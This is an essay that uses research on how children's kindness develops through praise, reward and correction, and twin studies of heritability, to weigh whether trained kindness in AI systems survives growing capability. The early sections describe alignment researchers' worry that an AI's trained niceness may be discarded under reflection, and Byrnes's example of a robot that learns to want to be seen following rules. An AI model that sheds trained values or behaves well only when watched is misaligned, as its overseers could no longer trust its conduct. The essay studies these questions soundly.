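# Human moral development as evidence on whether reinforced kindness survives growing intelligence

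## The question and the two analogies behind it

Children learn to treat other people well partly through praise, reward and correction, and much of this teaching happens while they are far less intelligent than they will later become. For example, a four-year-old girl gives her brother half of her biscuits. Her mother smiles, tells her she is a kind girl, and adds that her brother will share with her next time and that everybody likes people who share. Thirty years later the daughter can see that both reasons were wrong, because her brother did not share next time and plenty of well-liked people are stingy. She also knows that her mother praised her to make her behave this way, and she can work out far better than she could at four when giving will leave her worse off and nobody will notice. She may or may not go on giving despite this.

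Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people want, treat this ordinary story as evidence. Developers train language models to be considerate by rewarding considerate answers, and then make the models more capable. If reinforced kindness usually survives a child's growth into a much cleverer adult, perhaps it can survive in an AI too. Others reject the comparison with childhood and point instead to human evolution, which gives less reason for optimism. Both groups are asking whether kindness that began as rewarded behaviour lasts once the learner becomes much more intelligent and starts to question it.

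The answer matters more as people hand more over to machines. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call alignment urgent because people increasingly delegate consequential tasks to AI agents. They say the agents' speed, scale and opacity make them hard to supervise, and that human norms and institutions do not restrain them. Where supervision is weak, more depends on the system's own dispositions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill described the character of AI models as one of the most neglected influences on how the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will go. He favoured giving models prosocial drives over teaching them a particular moral view. That advice is good only if the drives persist as models become more capable.

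### The terms

If the mother's praise works, it does so by reinforcement, a change in a learner that makes behaviour or thoughts that led to reward more likely in similar situations. Praise that leaves the child unmoved reinforces nothing. Whether it moves her depends on her innate reward system, the inborn brain circuitry that determines which experiences reinforce behaviour, so her mother can't choose what effect a smile will have.

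Giving away the biscuits is prosocial behaviour, which is voluntary action that benefits others, such as sharing, helping or comforting. If the girl later shares with no adult in the room, and would think less of herself if she didn't, a psychologist would say that she has internalised the rule, meaning that she has come to follow it as her own after first following it for outside reasons.

General intelligence is the common factor behind performance on varied mental tests. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well on puzzles with shapes. IQ is the usual measure of this factor, and it compares a person with others of the same age. Someone who scores 100 at six and again at thirty has become much more capable, but the score has not changed. "More intelligent" can therefore mean either cleverer than other people or cleverer than one used to be. Reflection is different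 from both. It means examining one's own values and revising them in response to arguments or to conflicts between those values, and very clever people may do little of it.

The last term, "training objective", comes from machine learning and means the measure that determines what a learning or selection process strengthens. For a language model, it might be a score that human raters give to its answers. It is much less clear what the training objective is for a human, or whether there is one, and the two analogies are based on different answers.

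### Childhood and evolution

The childhood analogy compares a person's innate reward system to an AI's reward function, the rule that determines which outputs earn reward, and the adult's values to those of the trained model. Quintin Pope draws this comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In both cases, an individual learner's values come from its learning process and reward system operating in its particular environment. On this comparison, what a learner finds rewarding and what it ends up caring about look fairly closely related. Someone who grew up with dogs and was fond of them probably does not want a future without dogs, and Pope thinks such a person would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out if given great power over the future. He does not claim that people pursue reward itself. Most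 people would refuse to press a button that flooded their reward circuitry but killed someone they love, because they go on acting on the values they already have.

In the evolution analogy, natural selection is the trainer and the training objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Selection favoured only fitness, but it produced people who want food, sex and company, and who invented contraception once they were clever enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this is the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence. He concludes from it that abilities carry over to new circumstances better than alignment with the training objective does. His colleague Nate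 Soares makes the same comparison, and in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) he expects good behaviour that developers saw in a weaker system to fail when the system's abilities jump. In 2025 the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why the apparent helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope, and he again answered with the evolution analogy.

Both analogies end with the values of adults, but the childhood analogy tests whether a value that appeared early persists, while the evolution analogy tests whether the values that appeared match the objective. A learner could keep every value it ever had and still fail the second test.

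Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the childhood comparison. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that babies are not blank slates, that a child's response to kindness and to lectures about the golden rule depends on how human brains work, and that an AI in the same kindergarten would respond differently. If they are right, the comparison's value as evidence depends largely on how much of a child's kindness comes from her upbringing.

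### What the two sides predict

Pope developed shard theory with Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. It holds that values are influences on decisions that form through past reinforcement and are triggered by particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The pleasure of the smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it, which leaves the person drawn to that friend's company.

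A value of this kind affects which situations a person gets into, and so which of her tendencies grow. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) illustrates this with a student who has an offer from a top law school. The student dislikes an egoistic streak in himself and expects that environment to strengthen it, so he turns the offer down, even though the money would have served his other aims. Udell says the refusal is puzzling on the standard picture of an agent with one fixed set of goals. Shard theory predicts it, because the student's other values are still stronger than his egoism and he acts on them while they are. By the same logic, the grown-up daughter would avoid company that might make her stingy, and would be wary of an argument that would lead her to stop caring about anyone. So shard theorists expect people to protect their early values, and to do it more skilfully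 as they get better at seeing ahead. Udell was not sure of any of this, and wrote that the programme as a whole would probably not succeed.

The rival prediction comes from the coherence-based view that a capable mind will resolve its inner conflicts into consistent goals, and may discard trained dispositions in the process. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares describes the hope that a young mind rewarded for playing nicely will make kindness one of its core goals. He predicts that any such niceness in an AI will probably get "shredded under reflection", because small differences in how a mind settles its conflicts can decide whether it extends its niceness or drops it. The daughter, for example, might notice that she is generous to people in front of her and indifferent to people far away. She could resolve the inconsistency by caring about both, or she could decide that her generosity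 was only a habit.

The two camps agree more than this suggests. A reviewer of the shard theory posts, commenting under *Niceness is unnatural*, thought it plausible that an agent that values altruism, and endorses valuing it, will avoid any resolution it can foresee would remove the altruism. The reviewer also agreed that it is probably not easy to tie a value into the agent's reflection firmly enough to make it permanent. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the learner comes to endorse its kindness before it starts revising itself.

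Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), fits neither camp neatly. He expects future AIs to be ruthless by default, but he is dissatisfied with the usual explanations of why people are not, including shard theory and the idea that humans are not smart and reflective enough. His own explanation is that people have an inborn reward, which he calls Approval Reward, for the real or imagined approval of others. On that account, human reflection tends to favour whatever one's friends and idols would admire, and a mind without such a reward would have no reason to reach the same conclusions through reflection.

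### Four questions in one

How a praised toddler becomes a decent adult bears on four questions, which need not have the same answer.

The first question is whether reward can instil kindness at all. The girl might have shared anyway, or she might share only as long as the praise continues. Finding out requires a comparison with similar children whom nobody praised. If the praise did work, the second question is whether its effect lasts for years, which only following the same people over that time can answer. A girl who was generous at four could be selfish at fourteen and generous again at thirty for reasons unrelated to the praise.

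Whether kindness survives greater intelligence is harder to determine, because children also change in other ways as they become more intelligent. They make friends, gain a reputation to protect and learn the law, any of which could keep them considerate even if the effects of early training had faded. One way around this is to compare adults of higher and lower IQ, which holds age roughly fixed. But this compares different people, while the worry about AI concerns one system before and after a large gain in ability.

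The fourth question is whether kindness survives examination. Intelligence makes this examination possible but doesn't guarantee it. A brilliant surgeon may go her whole career without asking why she is considerate to her patients. Her kindness would then have lasted without undergoing the examination that Soares thinks will destroy kindness in an AI.

Separating the questions also shows where the disputants are answering different ones. Pope's remark about dogs answers the third question, since he claims that higher capability alone does not make a mind's values alien. On the fourth, he concedes that the result would depend on which person one picked, and that many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. Soares's prediction about niceness is mostly about the fourth question. The evolution analogy bears on the first, because it concerns whether a training process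 can put its objective into a mind at all, and on the third, because the mismatch became obvious only after people grew clever.

### Behaviour, motive and judgement

"Kindness" can refer to behaviour, motive or moral judgement. Kind behaviour is what a person does for others. Her motive is kind if she does it for the sake of their welfare. Sound moral judgement is the ability to tell what ought to happen and to give good reasons for it. People often have some of these without the others. A donor who gives a hospital a new wing in order to see his name on it behaves kindly without a kind motive. A grandfather who slips sweets to a diabetic child out of affection has the motive but lacks the judgement. An ethics lecturer could be skilled at analysing moral dilemmas and still treat the department secretary badly.

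Researchers also measure behaviour, motive and judgement in different ways. They can measure behaviour by counting how many stickers a child gives away, or by asking a teacher how often the child helps. They have to infer motive, for instance by removing the audience and the reward to see whether the helping continues, or by asking people, who tend to answer in their own favour. They test judgement by presenting a dilemma and scoring the answer or the reasoning behind it. A dilemma test is partly a reasoning test, so a clever person could be expected to do well on it without being any kinder than other people.

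The same distinctions between judgement, behaviour and motive apply to AI. On judgement, Soares does not think a language model's ability to learn to answer moral questions as well as it answers others is much evidence either way about alignment. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar point about behaviour, that an AI which imitates a drunk person does not thereby become drunk. On motive, Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers can score a system's outward behaviour during training but have no general way to give it a particular inner property or check that the property is there. Byrnes gives the example of a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it follows the rules. He thinks the robot would end up with something like a desire to be noticed following the rules, and no pride in following them.

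Parents have a version of this problem. The mother could see the act she praised, but not the girl's motive. The praise may have strengthened the girl's concern for her brother if she gave up her biscuits because he was crying, or her interest in who was watching if she did it because her mother had just walked in.

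## What reward does to a child's kindness

### From juice to sharing

Pope and Turner's account of where values come from starts with a baby who happens to taste some juice. The sweetness activates her innate reward system, which sets off credit assignment, a process in the brain that strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led up to the reward. At this age those are crude, perhaps just reaching for a pouch in front of her, so she first learns to reach when she sees a pouch.

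She is also learning to predict what she will see and feel next, which builds a world model, an internal picture of what is around her and what leads to what. Once her model includes pouches she can't see, she can turn round and crawl to the one behind her. If she gets a drink that way, credit assignment strengthens both the reach and the thought of where the juice is. After enough drinks she has what Pope and Turner call a juice shard, a value that favours plans ending with her drinking juice.

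On this account, the baby comes to want juice rather than reward. Credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts she had, and when the reward arrived she was thinking about the juice pouch. She wasn't thinking about her reward circuitry, because she didn't know it existed. By the time she learns about it, she has other values to judge it by.

Sharing could develop in the same way. Suppose the girl with the biscuits first let her brother have one because he was pulling at it. He beamed, and she found his smile rewarding, like the friend's smile in CHAI's example. As her world model came to include what he wants and feels, she could start planning to make him happy, for example by saving him a biscuit while he was out. The resulting value would be about her brother as long as she was thinking of him when the reward came, but it could be about being seen to share if she was watching her mother's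 face.

Pope and Turner also predict that altruism will be strongest in situations like those where it was reinforced. A child's early kindnesses mostly go to people she can see, whose faces change when she helps. So as an adult she should feel a strong pull to help a child crying in front of her and a weaker one to help thousands she only reads about. Most people do respond this way, but an inherited preference for kin and neighbours would produce much the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence for the theory. Experiments that vary the reward and then measure helping are a better test.

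### Paying toddlers to help

Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), found that toddlers who got toys for helping later helped less, though on the simplest reading of reinforcement they should have helped more.

In their experiment, a woman at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and reached for it without success, giving a toddler the chance to pick it up for her. As she reached, she offered some children a toy cube that made a box in the room jingle, and she handed it over when they helped. She thanked and praised other children when they helped, and with the rest she simply took the object and carried on. Once a child had helped five times, she stopped giving cubes or praise, and the child had to leave a musical toy to help her. Twelve children from each group reached this stage, and each had nine trials. Those who had earned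 cubes helped on 53% of the trials, compared with 81% for those who had been praised and 89% for those who had received neither.

A reward promised for something a person already likes doing can leave them less inclined to do it once the reward stops, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. *How Praise Can Motivate—or Stifle*, from the American Federation of Teachers, describes the classic experiment, which tested drawing rather than kindness. In 1973 Lepper, Greene and Nisbett gave some preschool children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing with markers. Some of them knew beforehand that drawing would earn the certificate, and others got it as a surprise. A week later, the children who had expected the certificate drew less than they had before, and less than children who had never received one. The surprised children drew about as much as the unrewarded ones.

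This result partly supports Pope and Turner. Both groups got the same certificate for the same activity, so the difference must come from what the children had in mind while drawing. In the theory, credit assignment works on thoughts, so a child who draws to get a certificate is practising getting certificates. But the theory also seems to predict that a surprise certificate will strengthen drawing, and the surprise certificate had no visible effect. It also isn't obvious why the promise of a cube should make toddlers help less than those who got nothing. If the cubes had only taught them to help when a cube was on offer, they would have kept their earlier tendency to help.

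One possible explanation is that missing an expected reward discourages the child, so each unrewarded act of help might weaken the tendency to help a little more. The usual explanation among psychologists is that the child notices she helped and got a cube, and concludes that she was helping for the cube. Warneken and Tomasello doubt that children of 20 months can reason so abstractly, and suggest that the children may come to see helping as a means to something better.

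*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) provides some evidence on which explanation is right. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, three of which rolled to the child and one to the puppet. During training, some children got a promised gift for giving up a marble, some got praise and some got neither. Afterwards the gifts stopped. In the first experiment, with 48 children, those who had received gifts then shared marbles less often than either of the other groups. When an adult later handed out dice just as unequally, none of the children who had received gifts gave one up. If their disappointment had been building up, their sharing should have fallen from one trial to the next, but it did not. With only three trials of each kind, the study could have missed a slow decline, but sharing seems to have meant something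 different to these children as soon as the gifts ended.

The puppet had handed out the gifts, so the children might have been getting back at it for stopping. Ulber and her colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 48 other children and had an adult give the gifts. In the two experiments combined, children still shared marbles and dice less after receiving gifts, though the marble result was weaker the second time. The result of a third test, with stickers, did not replicate. Children who had received gifts gave away fewer of their six stickers in the first experiment, but every group gave about two in the second. The gift group did wait longer before giving, until the puppet had begged more plainly.

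The effect on dice sharing is also interesting because nobody had ever given these children anything for sharing dice. If a value were tied closely to the situation that formed it, dice sharing should not have changed. But the children were still playing with the same puppet in a session of about 25 minutes, so the situation had hardly changed.

Overjustification in general has a lot of support. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled the results of many experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis and found harm from expected rewards across tasks and ages, though Judy Cameron, David Pierce and others dispute that the harm is so widespread. But this literature is mostly about puzzles and drawing, and the evidence on kindness is thin. Zapata Ramírez (2024) repeated the toddler experiment with 51 four-year-olds, using toy banknotes as the reward, in an undergraduate thesis from Medellín, *Las recompensas extrínsecas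 y las tendencias altruistas*. All 18 children in the banknote group went on to help on every unpaid trial. That does not refute the earlier result, because nearly all the other children helped every time too, which left no room for a difference to appear. Also, promised rewards are the ones that do the damage, and the experimenter seems to have handed over the banknotes after the children helped, without promising them beforehand.

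The child's upbringing may matter as well. Zapata Ramírez describes a 1989 experiment by Fabes and colleagues in which schoolchildren sorted coloured paper to help children in hospital. Rewards reduced later, unrewarded sorting mainly among children whose mothers approved of using rewards. Perhaps children who are used to deals at home are quicker to see a reward for helping as a deal.

These findings all concern children who were already helpful. Overjustification can only weaken a motive that already exists, and both research teams dropped the children who would not help or share during training. Warneken and Tomasello lost 18 of their 54 toddlers before the final stage. Eight would not leave their parent, five wandered about without ever helping, and five helped too seldom. The experiments therefore show that a toy can weaken a child's existing kindness, but they can't show whether a toy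 could encourage kindness in a child who has none. Both teams allow that rewards might be useful in that case.

### What praise does

Parents mostly reward kindness with a smile and a few words, and we can't infer the effects of such praise from the results for toys. Calling praise a reinforcer doesn't help, because a reinforcer is by definition something that works. Henderlong and Lepper make this objection in *The Effects of Praise on Children’s Intrinsic Motivation* (2002), and argue that praise can raise a child's motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the child takes it to mean. Corpus and Good (2020) looked at the question again and found the same range of effects.

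In the experiments with toddlers and three-year-olds, praise neither reduced nor measurably increased helping and sharing, but the children already helped and shared so readily that there was little room for improvement. In the 1999 meta-analysis, praise led both children and college students to say they found a task more interesting, but only the college students chose to spend more of their free time on it.

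Praise can backfire when an adult uses it to control a child. Kast and Connor gave schoolchildren written feedback on word puzzles, and some of the praise added that the adult would like them to do even better next time. Those children were less interested in the puzzles than children who got plain praise or no feedback, apparently because the added sentence made the compliment an instruction.

The target of the praise also matters. In 1980 Grusec and Redler had children win marbles in a game and give some to poor children. An adult then praised either the act or the child. *Parents This Is How They Mess With Our Minds*, a ZNetwork magazine piece hostile to such techniques, gives wording that matches the experiment: some children heard that it was good to have given marbles away, and others heard "you're the kind of person who likes to help others whenever you can". According to Ulber and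 colleagues, both kinds of praise led to larger donations than no praise. But when the children had another chance to share a few weeks later, those who had been told they were helpful people tended to be more generous.

This fits Pope and Turner's account fairly well if we consider the world model. Praise for giving away marbles is about marbles, but a child can apply the concept "helpful person" to herself in the playground or at her grandmother's house, so a value attached to that concept will become active in more places. This also explains why age should matter, since the child needs the concept first. Grusec and Redler found that praising character worked better at about age eight. It had no lasting effect at five, and by ten both kinds of praise worked. In *Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Consequences of Praising Altruism*, Mills and Grusec (1989) tested another group of eight-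 and nine-year-olds and found that only praise for character improved their sharing and the way they saw themselves.

A label can encourage a child to help even before the child has done anything. TIME reports that children were up to 29% more likely to clear up after themselves when adults asked them "to be helpers" instead of "to help".

There are two reasons for caution. One is that research on schoolwork suggests the opposite. Carol Dweck and her colleagues found that children who were told they were clever came to think of cleverness as fixed, and that such children avoid hard tasks that might prove them stupid. AFT accordingly advises teachers to praise what the child did. A girl who believes she is kind and then bites her brother might decide that she isn't kind after all. The other reason is that children can start acting generously in more situations without caring more about others.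 Perhaps the eight-year-olds gave away more marbles because they liked thinking of themselves as generous, which is the kind of motive one would expect if Byrnes is right about Approval Reward.

More praise does not reliably go with more kindness either. Henderlong and Lepper cite a 1991 study in which Grusec found that the four-year-olds whose mothers praised them most for kind acts were, if anything, less kind. The praise may have discouraged them, but mothers of less helpful children might also praise help more when it comes. Henderlong and Lepper also mention the Gusii of Kenya as a people who may not use explicit praise at all. When Beatrice and John Whiting compared children from six cultures in the 1970s, the children of a Gusii community were the most helpful, and praise was probably not what taught them to help. They also had the most real work to do, including looking after younger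 siblings.

### Helping before anyone rewards it

Young children may not need to be taught to help others, and reward may have little to do with why they start. Warneken and Tomasello found that infants of 14 to 18 months help strangers without getting anything for it, and they argue that children so young have had few chances to earn rewards for helping. Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016) list further evidence in *Toddlers Help Anonymously*. Toddlers help whether or not they are watched or thanked, and they help people who are facing away and don't know that anything is wrong.

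But parents start rewarding help early too. A one-year-old who hands over a dropped spoon gets a delighted "thank you!", and this may happen several times a day for months before she takes part in a study. So if she helps in a laboratory without reward, she may still have learned to help through earlier rewards. Ulber and colleagues write that they can't tell whether their three-year-olds had the motive to share from the beginning or first learned it from others and then made it their own.

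Audun Dahl and colleagues tested the reply experimentally in *Explicit Scaffolding Increases Simple Helping in Younger Infants* (2017). They gave 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months simple chances to help, and encouraged and praised half of them. Among infants under 15 months, those encouraged and praised helped twice as often as the others, and they went on helping more for several trials after the adults had stopped. Older infants helped just as much without encouragement and praise. So the two together can increase helping in infants who are only starting to help, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also suggests that experiments with children aged 20 months or three years come too late to detect the increase. It doesn't show that the infants would never have helped on their own, and some in the other half did.

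A toddler may also enjoy giving, in which case each gift she makes reinforces the next. This possibility suits Pope and Turner better than it suits either side of this argument, because their theory needs a reward but doesn't need an adult to supply it.

*Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children* (Aknin, Hamlin and Dunn, 2012) first reported that toddlers enjoy giving, but it tested only 20 children, and an adult had told them to give, so they might have been pleased to do as they were told. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 134 toddlers aged roughly 16 to 24 months and added a way to check this. An experimenter gave each child eight crackers or similar treats, then asked the child to give one of these to a toy monkey, to give the monkey a treat the experimenter had just found, and to take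 a found treat for themselves. The child also watched the experimenter feed the monkey. Parents sat with their eyes shut and listened to music through headphones. Coders who saw only the child's face rated it from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 5 is a small smile.

| What happened | Average happiness |
|---|---|
| Child gave the monkey a found treat | 5.16 |
| Child gave the monkey one of her own | 5.07 |
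| Child watched the experimenter feed the monkey | 4.94 |
| Child received eight treats | 4.32 |
| Child took a found treat for herself | 4.21 |

The children were also following an instruction when they took a treat, but they looked close to neutral, so obedience does not explain why they smiled when giving. In the 2012 study toddlers looked happiest when they gave up something of their own, but that result did not hold up in this larger group, where it made no difference whose treat they gave.

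The monkey's reaction makes the result harder to interpret. It said "yum, yum, yum" whenever it ate, so the children saw this when they gave and when they watched, but not when they got treats themselves. Most of the difference in the table is between the occasions when the monkey ate and those when it didn't. Children scored only a tenth or two of a point higher when they gave the treat themselves than when they watched. Tan and colleagues found no link between how happy the monkey seemed and how happy the child was, but the experimenter had kept the monkey's enthusiasm nearly constant, so a link would have been hard to detect. They think that toddlers like to see others get what they need, but the children may also just have enjoyed the monkey's "yum".

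Another experiment supports the kinder interpretation. Warneken (2015) describes a study in which two-year-olds' pupils widened, a sign of arousal, as they watched someone fail to reach an object. The children relaxed once the person had it, whether they or a bystander had helped. A child who wanted credit, or just wanted to join in, should have cared who helped. These children apparently wanted the problem solved, as we would expect if they cared about the person getting help and not about a reward for giving it.

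Tan and colleagues describe giving as self-reinforcing, but they did not test whether the toddlers who smiled most gave more later on. Their study also doesn't show where the pleasure in giving comes from. The pleasure was no greater in the older toddlers than in the younger ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that parents build it up during those months. But even a 16-month-old has often been smiled at for sharing food, so parents could have begun to build it up earlier.

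### Correction

Children also learn to be kind from what happens after they have been unkind, and the psychologist Martin Hoffman thought these moments mattered a great deal. A parent whose son has pushed another boy over can threaten him, punish him or withdraw affection. Or the parent can use what Hoffman called induction and say, "You pushed him, and now he's crying because his knee hurts." Hoffman argued that a child who is already upset by the other's tears will feel guilty out of sympathy when he learns that he caused them. Later he may remember that pushing hurts people but forget that his mother told him so, and the idea then feels like his own.

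Hoffman also thought that the amount of pressure had to be right. A child under no pressure may not listen, but one under too much gets frightened or angry and thinks about what will happen to him. Hoffman was working long before shard theory, but his view is close to what credit assignment would predict, since a child who is thinking about his coming punishment will learn about the punishment.

The psychologist Adam Grant, drawing on reviews of research by Nancy Eisenberg and David Shaffer, gives parents similar advice. He recommends that they tell the child they are disappointed, explain how the act affected the other person and how to put it right, and make clear that they expect better. Much of the evidence behind such advice is correlational, and the link may have other causes. Parents may reason more with children who are easy to reason with. Parents who explain patiently may also pass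 on genes for patience.

Grazyna Kochanska found that the way a child obeys a parent can show whether the child has accepted the rule. In a 1995 study, she and Nazan Aksan watched about a hundred mothers ask their two- and three-year-olds to tidy up toys and to keep away from some attractive ones on a shelf. Some children tidied eagerly without reminders, as if it were their own idea, which Kochanska calls committed compliance. Others tidied only while their mother kept prompting, which she calls situational compliance. Both groups might leave the floor equally clean, but when the children were alone, those who had shown more committed compliance were better at keeping to the rules. Situational compliance did not predict this.

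Committed compliance was also more common when mother and child enjoyed each other's company. This suggests that a good relationship makes a child more willing to adopt her mother's aims, though a child's cheerful, easygoing temperament could explain both the enjoyment and the compliance. Also, leaving toys on a shelf shows obedience rather than kindness.

### Motives and bargains

Rewards do increase helping while they are on offer. Hao and Du (2021), in *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, cite an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward for it. Hao and Du consider this consistent with the toddlers' helping less after earning cubes, because Guttmann and colleagues measured helping while the reward was still available. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether children keep helping once the rewards stop.

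Whether reward gives a child a motive to be kind or only teaches her to expect something in return seems to depend on why she thinks she is helping when she is rewarded. A toy promised in advance gives her a reason that has nothing to do with the other person, so she has less reason to help once the toy is gone. Praise that also tells her what to do works similarly. The other person's relief is a reward she can get only by helping or by seeing someone else help, so whatever it strengthens is likely to be about that person. Induction also draws her attention to the other person, after she has done harm. Praise for her character falls between these cases. It affects her behavior in more situations than praise for the act does, but it may strengthen her wish to be a kind person more than her interest in anyone else.

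This is an interpretation of the evidence, and no single experiment has tested all of it. The experiments with toys and praise lasted from half an hour to a few weeks, and even a year-long mentoring trial covers only a small part of childhood.

Still, it suggests how to interpret the three things the mother told her daughter in the biscuit example. One, that she was kind, could become part of how the girl sees herself, though probably not at four. The other two, about her brother's next turn and about being liked, offered her something in return for kindness. The mother could instead have said, "Look how pleased he is," which gives a reason to be kind that would still hold thirty years later.

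## How much of kindness is inborn

A mother who says "Look how pleased he is" can only teach her daughter to be kind if the girl likes seeing her brother pleased. Pope and Turner take this for granted. In their account, the girl finds his smile rewarding, and credit assignment reinforces what led to it. But her mother didn't make smiles rewarding. So upbringing may instil kindness, or it may only bring out something that nearly every human child is ready to develop. In that case, the same upbringing might not work on a learner with a different kind of brain.

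### How twin studies work

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home, so if identical twins are more alike in kindness than non-identical twins, the extra similarity probably comes from their genes.

The geneticist Douglas Falconer turned this idea into a calculation that divides the differences between people on a trait into three parts. Heritability is the part that goes with genetic differences. Shared environment is the part due to influences other than genes that make children of one family alike. Non-shared environment is the rest, which includes influences that make twins differ as well as measurement error.

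Let rMZ be the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ the correlation between non-identical (dizygotic) twins. Identical twins are alike because of all the heritability plus the shared environment. Non-identical twins are alike because of half the heritability plus the shared environment. Subtracting rDZ from rMZ therefore leaves half the heritability, which gives two formulas:

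heritability = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

shared environment = 2rDZ − rMZ

Suppose researchers score a few thousand twins on how often they help others, and find a correlation of 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for non-identical twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.45 − 0.25), or 40%, and shared environment is 2 × 0.25 − 0.45, or 5%. The remaining 55% is non-shared environment and error. Researchers now usually fit statistical models instead of using these formulas, but the logic is the same.

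The method assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect kindness. If they do, the formulas count the result as genetic. Studies of other kinds of relatives have similar problems. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that a trait parents teach their children can follow the same pattern as one inherited genetically, and that researchers then need adopted or fostered children to tell the two apart. Grose-Fifer's textbook chapter *Nature-Nurture and Twin Studies* describes the field's methods as ingenious but often inconclusive.

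Heritability measures how much of the difference in a trait among a particular group of people is explained by genes, not how much genes contribute to the trait itself. For example, people develop two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer than two legs lost one through accident or illness, so the heritability of having two legs is close to zero.

### Estimates for behaviour and values

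In the largest study of kindness in young twins, *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, Knafo and Plomin (2006) used parents' ratings of 9,424 British pairs at ages two, three, four and seven. Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The prosocial personality and its facets*, asked the mothers of 183 pairs of Israeli seven-year-olds about sharing, helping, kindness, social concern and empathic concern, and estimated the heritability of what these had in common. Hur and Rushton (2007), in *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, collected mothers' ratings of 514 pairs in South Korea.

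Two more studies asked children about their values. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, in *Values in Middle Childhood*, gave a picture-based survey to 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, gave a questionnaire to 271 pairs of German twins. Psychologists call the values closest to kindness self-transcendence, which means concern for others' welfare rather than one's own success.

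| Age | What was measured | Heritability | Shared environment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prosocial behaviour, rated by parents | 32% | 47% | Knafo and Plomin |
| 7 | Prosocial behaviour, rated by parents | 61% | 3% | Knafo and Plomin |
| 7 | Common factor in five kinds of prosocial behaviour, rated by mothers | 69% | None | Knafo-Noam and colleagues |
| 2 to 9 | Prosocial behaviour, rated by mothers | 55% | None | Hur and Rushton |
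| 7 | Self-transcendence, reported by children | 29% | None | Uzefovsky and colleagues |
| 7 to 11 | Several values, reported by children | 34–49% | None | Knafo and Spinath |

"None" means that the researchers' best model included no effect of shared environment. A study of a few hundred pairs can easily miss a small effect.

The British figures change a great deal between ages two and seven. By Falconer's formulas, they correspond to correlations of roughly 0.79 for identical twins and 0.63 for non-identical twins at age two, and 0.64 and 0.34 at seven. Both kinds of twins grew less alike, but the non-identical twins did so much faster.

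Part of this may come from the parents' ratings. A mother who thinks all toddlers are sweet will rate both of her twins highly, and her leniency will show up in the estimates as shared environment. But *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* found the same trend without parents' ratings. Researchers watched 409 pairs of twins between 14 and 36 months old while their mothers or an examiner pretended to be in pain. Genetic effects on the children's responses grew with age, and the effects of shared environment shrank. Children who showed more empathy also helped more, and this link was mainly environmental. That may mean children have to learn what to do about another person's pain, even if they are born ready to notice it.

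Estimates for older people are similar. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, found significant heritabilities of 24.5% to 85.7% and generally weaker effects of shared environment. Vukasović and Bratko's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 studies estimated the heritability of personality, including agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, at about 40%.

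The result depends a lot on the measure. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* contrasts the high figures from parents' reports with an experiment in which children aged seven to nine could compensate another person. In the experiment, neither genes nor shared environment had a significant effect. Chance affects a single task more than a parent's rating, which sums up months of behaviour. But parents may also be rating a general impression that their child is nice.

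Some parts of kindness seem to depend more on the home. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested how well 344 seven-year-old twins could identify emotions from faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, so the study found no sign that this skill is heritable. Families apparently differ in how well they teach children to recognize feelings, though they may differ less in how much they make children care about other people's feelings.

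DNA studies give lower estimates of the heritability of empathy than twin studies do. The twin estimate is about 35%, according to a meta-analysis described in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge*. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* estimated heritability directly from the DNA of 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe and got 11%. DNA studies of this kind detect only the effects of common genetic variants, so they should give a lower number, but the twin estimates may also be too high.

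### Why a small family effect doesn't rule out reinforcement

Shared environment measures only the effects of differences between families. If every family smiles at a child who shares, those smiles could be the whole reason that children share, and a twin study would still find a shared-environment effect of zero. So these figures don't show that by the age of seven it hardly matters whether parents praise kindness.

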